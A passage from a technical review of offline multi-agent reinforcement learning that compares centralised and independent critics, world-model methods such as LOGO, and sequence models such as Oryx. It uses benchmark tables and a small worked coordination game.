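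The two-agent HalfCheetah scores may not use the same scale. Independent DDPG scored 120 on expert data, 157 on medium data and 719 on medium-replay data. Formanek and colleagues describe these scores as returns normalised by the dataset's average, which would explain the rise, because a decent policy scores higher when the dataset's average is lower. The best published scores fall from 118.5 to 81.3 to 59.5 across the same datasets, as they would on a single fixed scale. If the scales differ, the wins on medium and medium-replay data are invalid. Leaving both out gives 33 of 45, which hardly changes the overall result.

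Other scores above the expert level are more credible. On six-agent HalfCheetah, where scores are raw returns, independent DDPG averaged 4,764 with expert data. This exceeds the best episode in what appears to be the same dataset, but Kim and Sycara's learner with critic clipping later scored even higher.

### The 2026 comparison in one codebase

Lee and colleagues trained every version themselves rather than copying scores. In 16,384 runs, they compared an independent critic, a VDN sum, a mixing network and a joint critic on four continuous-control tasks, with four datasets per task, eight seeds and four settings for each policy update. The three learning targets were the ordinary one, SARSA and implicit Q-learning. Implicit Q-learning took half of the runs because they tried two values of its extra setting.

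One of the two policy updates maximises the estimated value while a cloning term keeps the policy near the data. With an independent critic and the ordinary target, this update is close to the independent DDPG baseline of 2024. The other update, advantage-weighted regression, trains the policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those whose estimated value is above average.

Four tasks, three targets and two policy updates gave 24 configurations in which to rank the four critics. The mixing network, stabilised by scale-invariant value normalisation, came first or second in 17 of them. If the four critics were equally good, it would do so in about 12. The probability of 17 or more by chance would be about 3% if the configurations were independent, but they share tasks and datasets, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

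A count of first and second places also ignores the size of the differences, so a critic that is slightly better everywhere can have the same count as one that is far better. The ranking uses the best score each combination achieved, which favours methods whose results vary widely between settings.

The choice of policy update also had a large effect, while the learning target mattered much less. Advantage-weighted regression gave more reliable results with every critic. Maximising the value with a behaviour-cloning term sometimes did well on expert data but often collapsed, which Lee and colleagues attribute to policies moving towards joint actions outside the data. Replacing an independent critic with a mixing network may therefore help less than changing the policy update.

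On StarCraft, the differences between critics depended on the benchmark version. All four performed about equally on good and medium data for the older scenarios 3m and 2s3z. The mixing network performed better on replay data for two five-against-five scenarios from SMACv2, the less predictable second version of the benchmark. When Lee and colleagues added their mixing network to OMIGA, OMIGA's results on older StarCraft tasks improved with medium data and stayed about the same with good data.

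The study acknowledges that its tasks involve only weak dependence between agents and give frequent rewards. It also left out CQL penalties, so it did not test the discrete baseline that did well in 2024.

### How both findings can hold

The 2024 study tested whether simple methods could match published scores, while the 2026 study compared critics with everything else held fixed to find which works best. The published methods that the simple baselines matched did not include a stabilised mixing network, so the baselines could match MAICQ, OMIGA or CFCQL on most datasets and still be worse than a well-trained mixing network.

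A small game from Lee and colleagues shows how the answer can also depend on the data. One agent first chooses between a safe state, where the team earns 7 whatever it does, and a risky state, where the payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner's first action | Partner's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Own first action** | 0 | 1 |
| **Own second action** | 1 | 8 |

The dataset contains every combination equally often. The best-fitting sum of individual values gives the pair of actions worth 8 a value of only 6.5, so a VDN team chooses the safe state. A monotonic mixing network can represent these payoffs because switching to the second action always raises the reward. In the experiment, the team using this network chose the risky state and found the best outcome.

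The result for an independent learner can be worked out by hand. In the risky state, its second action earned 1 half the time and 8 the other half, for an average of 4.5. It also chooses the safe state, and it does so with a wider margin than the VDN team. Now suppose that the partner took its second action in a fraction $p$ of the records. The independent learner's value for its own second action becomes

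$$(1-p)\times 1+p\times 8=1+7p,$$

which exceeds 7 when $p$ is above 6/7, or about 86%. With data from a team that nearly always coordinated, the independent learner also chooses the risky state and earns 8. The same learner on the same task can therefore look as good as a mixing network or clearly worse, depending on who produced the data.

The StarCraft averages only partly fit this. The independent learner was close to CFCQL on expert data and furthest behind on medium data, where the recorded teammates probably coordinated less often. But it was also close on medium-replay data and ahead on mixed data. Differences in code and tuning between the two groups could explain some of this.

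The task also matters, because a critic that models combinations of actions adds little when each agent's best action depends little on its teammates' choices. This would explain why all the critics did about equally well on the older StarCraft tasks, and it is consistent with the theory of low interaction rank. A tie between an independent learner and a centralised method on 3m is therefore weak evidence that they would tie on a task that requires close coordination.

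### World models

Like MOMA-PPO, several recent methods learn a model of the environment, or world model, and use it to generate more data. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzle it Out*, propose a world model called LOGO. It first predicts what each agent will observe next, then combines these predictions into the next state of the whole environment and the reward. A second part of the network predicts the next state directly. When the two state predictions differ, the learner treats the generated record as uncertain and samples it less often. The policies learn from both real and generated records, using multi-agent CQL with a cloning term.

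Whether generated data helps depends on the quality of the world model that produces it. On expert data for 6h_vs_8z, multi-agent CQL scored 16.8 without generated data, 15.6 with data from an older world model and 19.1 with data from LOGO. LOGO had the highest average on 18 of 20 StarCraft datasets and 10 of 12 robot datasets.

Li and colleagues compared LOGO with only one independent method that lacks a world model, OMAR, and they tested it on StarCraft but not on the robots. Average returns over the twenty StarCraft datasets were 16.5 for LOGO, 16.0 for CFCQL, 15.2 for OMAR and 13.6 for multi-agent CQL. Relative to the centralised methods, OMAR did much better here than in the CFCQL paper, although that paper reported win rates rather than returns. The study includes neither behaviour cloning nor independent Q-learning with CQL.

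Including the missing baselines could change the conclusion for the robots. The table compares LOGO with the 2024 baselines. The data appear to be the same, since both papers give 774.18 for OMIGA on medium-replay Hopper data. The OMIGA scores come from the OMIGA paper.

| Robot | Data | Independent DDPG with cloning | MADDPG with CQL | OMIGA | LOGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Expert | 3,553 | 82 | 860 | 1,086 |
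| | Medium | 795 | 1,746 | 1,189 | 1,303 |
| | Medium-replay | 231 | 1,738 | 774 | 1,659 |
| HalfCheetah | Expert | 4,764 | −107 | 3,384 | 3,534 |
| | Medium | 2,739 | 3,351 | 3,608 | 2,805 |
| | Medium-replay | 3,381 | 2,795 | 2,505 | 2,567 |
| Ant | Expert | 1,031 | 2,053 | 2,055 | 2,064 |
| | Medium | 366 | 1,395 | 1,418 | 1,441 |
| | Medium-replay | 859 | 952 | 1,105 | 1,253 |

LOGO has the highest score only on Ant. Two years earlier, independent DDPG had scored more than three times as high as LOGO on expert Hopper data. As in the 2024 study, the scores come from different groups' code, which weakens the comparison. But it still shows that a new method can have the highest score in its own paper's table without beating a simple baseline that was already public.

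*Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, the lack of full state information in many real datasets. The method infers a hidden team state from all the agents' observations and actions, then trains several world models on it. The policies are trained inside these models with a centralised critic, after which each agent acts using only its own history. The paper reports competitive results on partially observable robot tasks.

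Xiong and colleagues decide when the models are good enough by measuring how far their predictions differ from the true environment, averaged over recorded situations and joint actions. The true environment is unknown, so this difference cannot be computed directly, but it equals the models' average prediction loss minus a constant. When the loss on held-out records falls, the difference therefore falls by the same amount. The average leaves out errors on joint actions missing from the dataset, such as (A, A) in the XOR dataset, which contains only (A, B) and (B, A). Their theoretical guarantee therefore depends on how well the data cover joint actions.

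### Sequence models

Sequence models take centralisation further by choosing the agents' actions one after another. With $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ for all the agents' histories, the joint policy is

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi_k(a_k \mid \boldsymbol{\tau},a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}).$$

In the XOR game, the second agent sees whether the first chose A or B and takes the other action, so the team always earns 1. Oryx, introduced in 2025, uses this kind of policy. It combines a sequence network called Sable with a version of ICQ in which each agent's action depends on the actions already chosen.

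Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether sequence models can handle tasks missing from their training data, such as a new warehouse layout with a different number of robots. They trained Oryx and two other versions of Sable, one with a CQL penalty and one with behaviour cloning. Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the average score on unseen tasks by 5.4 in the warehouse environment, by 3.2 in the StarCraft-like SMAX, and by 1.3 to 2.9 in two other environments. In the warehouse, adding records from the same tasks improved performance on those tasks but helped little on new ones.

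All three models use the same centralised network, so the experiment compares training methods and does not show what centralisation contributes. Hidaoui and colleagues leave decentralised methods for future work. An independent baseline would need careful interpretation, because a sequence model requires every agent's history and the earlier agents' choices each time the team acts. If independent agents scored lower, the gap would include the effect of acting without communication as well as any weakness in how they learned.
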